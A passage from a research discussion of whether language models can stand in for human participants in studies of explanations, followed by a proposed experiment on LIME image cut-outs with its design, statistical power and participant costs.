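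The broadest test so far is by Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They gave adapted versions of five studies of explanations to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, and compared how people and models ranked the explanations. They did not expect the scores themselves to match. Two badly adjusted thermometers can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer, provided that their errors are similar in both. If μ is people's average score for an explanation and ε is the model's error on it, the ranking of two explanations is safe when:

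|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

Every model's rankings tended to agree with people's overall, but some comparisons were uncertain. In one study, people had improved a classifier using three kinds of explanation. Twelve of the 14 models produced rankings that correlated positively with the human ranking, but the correlation was clearly above zero for only five. Three explanations can be ranked in only six ways, and half of these correlate positively with any given ranking, so a positive result is weak evidence. Explanations with similar scores are also hard to rank. In a study of teaching, people scored 63.6 per cent with one explanation and 61.4 per cent with another. To rank these two reliably, a model's errors on them would have to agree within 2.2 points.

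Other recent results on simulating participants with language models are less favourable. Wang and Hu used simulated users to repeat a study in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. In the main comparison, the best simulated user's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no variation would have been off by 4.6. Wang and Hu used open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. In Gröner and Chiou (2026), *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, GPT-4o's answers showed signs of bias and lacked the depth needed to simulate the 30 human participants accurately.

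Some researchers now report findings about the usefulness of explanations without testing any people. Lukassen and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as readers and found that written explanations of forecasts increased confidence but did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. It is still unknown whether people would respond the same way.

None of the five studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted used cut-outs, and there are reasons to expect cut-outs to be a hard case. To rank displays correctly, a model would have to make similar errors on every kind, but the results of Pu and colleagues suggest its errors can differ greatly between kinds of incomplete picture. A model might therefore rank scattered and solid regions in the wrong order because the black gaps in each affect it differently. It may also have seen the photographs during training, especially if they come from ImageNet.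 To guard against a similar risk in the teaching study, Kenny and colleagues replaced a well-known formula for blood alcohol with invented data.

Models are more useful before the experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes debugging a draft study with simulated participants, by reading their reasoning to check whether they interpret a question as the researchers intended. For a study of cut-outs, models could find ambiguous instructions and suggest synonyms for the scoring list, but the recognition rates should come from people.

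### A study that would settle the pilot's open questions

The pilot left open whether the selection of regions mattered, whether wrong-label cut-outs conveyed the network's answer, and whether people learned anything about the network. The first two need a recognition experiment:

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 120 everyday objects that one network labels correctly and another doesn't, with each network correct on half; at least 90% of a separate group can name the object in the complete photograph |
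| Displays | LIME cut-out for the correct label, LIME cut-out for the wrong label, human-made cut-out, random regions from the object, grey outline of the correct-label cut-out, whole photograph |
| Area | equal for all displays of a photograph except the whole one |
| Participants | 240 people; each sees 60 photographs once, ten per display |
| Task | free naming, with "don't know" allowed and counted |
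| Scoring | true object and wrong label separately, by raters who don't know the display |
| Network check | every display goes through both networks, with the fill that people see |
| Analysis | mixed model with terms for person and photograph, registered in advance |

Each photograph would have 20 viewers per display. If the true difference between two displays varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of about 9 points. Four times as many participants would lower the detectable difference only to 8 points. Adding photographs would help more, since twice as many, with the same participants, would lower it to about 7.

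If people name the object more often from LIME's regions than from random parts of the same object, LIME's choice of regions helps them recognize it. If they do nearly as well with the grey outlines, most of that success comes from the shape of the regions. If people give the wrong label more often for wrong-label cut-outs than for random regions, those cut-outs reveal something about the network's mistake. Choosing photographs on which two networks disagree makes the comparison fair, but because such photographs are not typical, the overall recognition rate would not apply to photographs in general.

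The third question needs a separate experiment like that of Sixt and colleagues, with new participants and networks whose biases the researchers know. One group would see photographs with the network's labels and scores, a second would also see cut-outs, and a third would see placebo cut-outs in place of the real ones. All participants would then say which features the network relied on and predict its labels for new photographs, with a bonus for each correct answer. The experiment should use at least ten networks, some relying on a region such as the background and others on a property such as colour, because cut-outs should help much more with the first kind of bias than with the second.

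Paying the 240 people in the recognition experiment for half an hour each would cost about £1,400 at the rate Sixt and colleagues paid, £11.45 an hour. This excludes fees and the cost of preparing the cut-outs.
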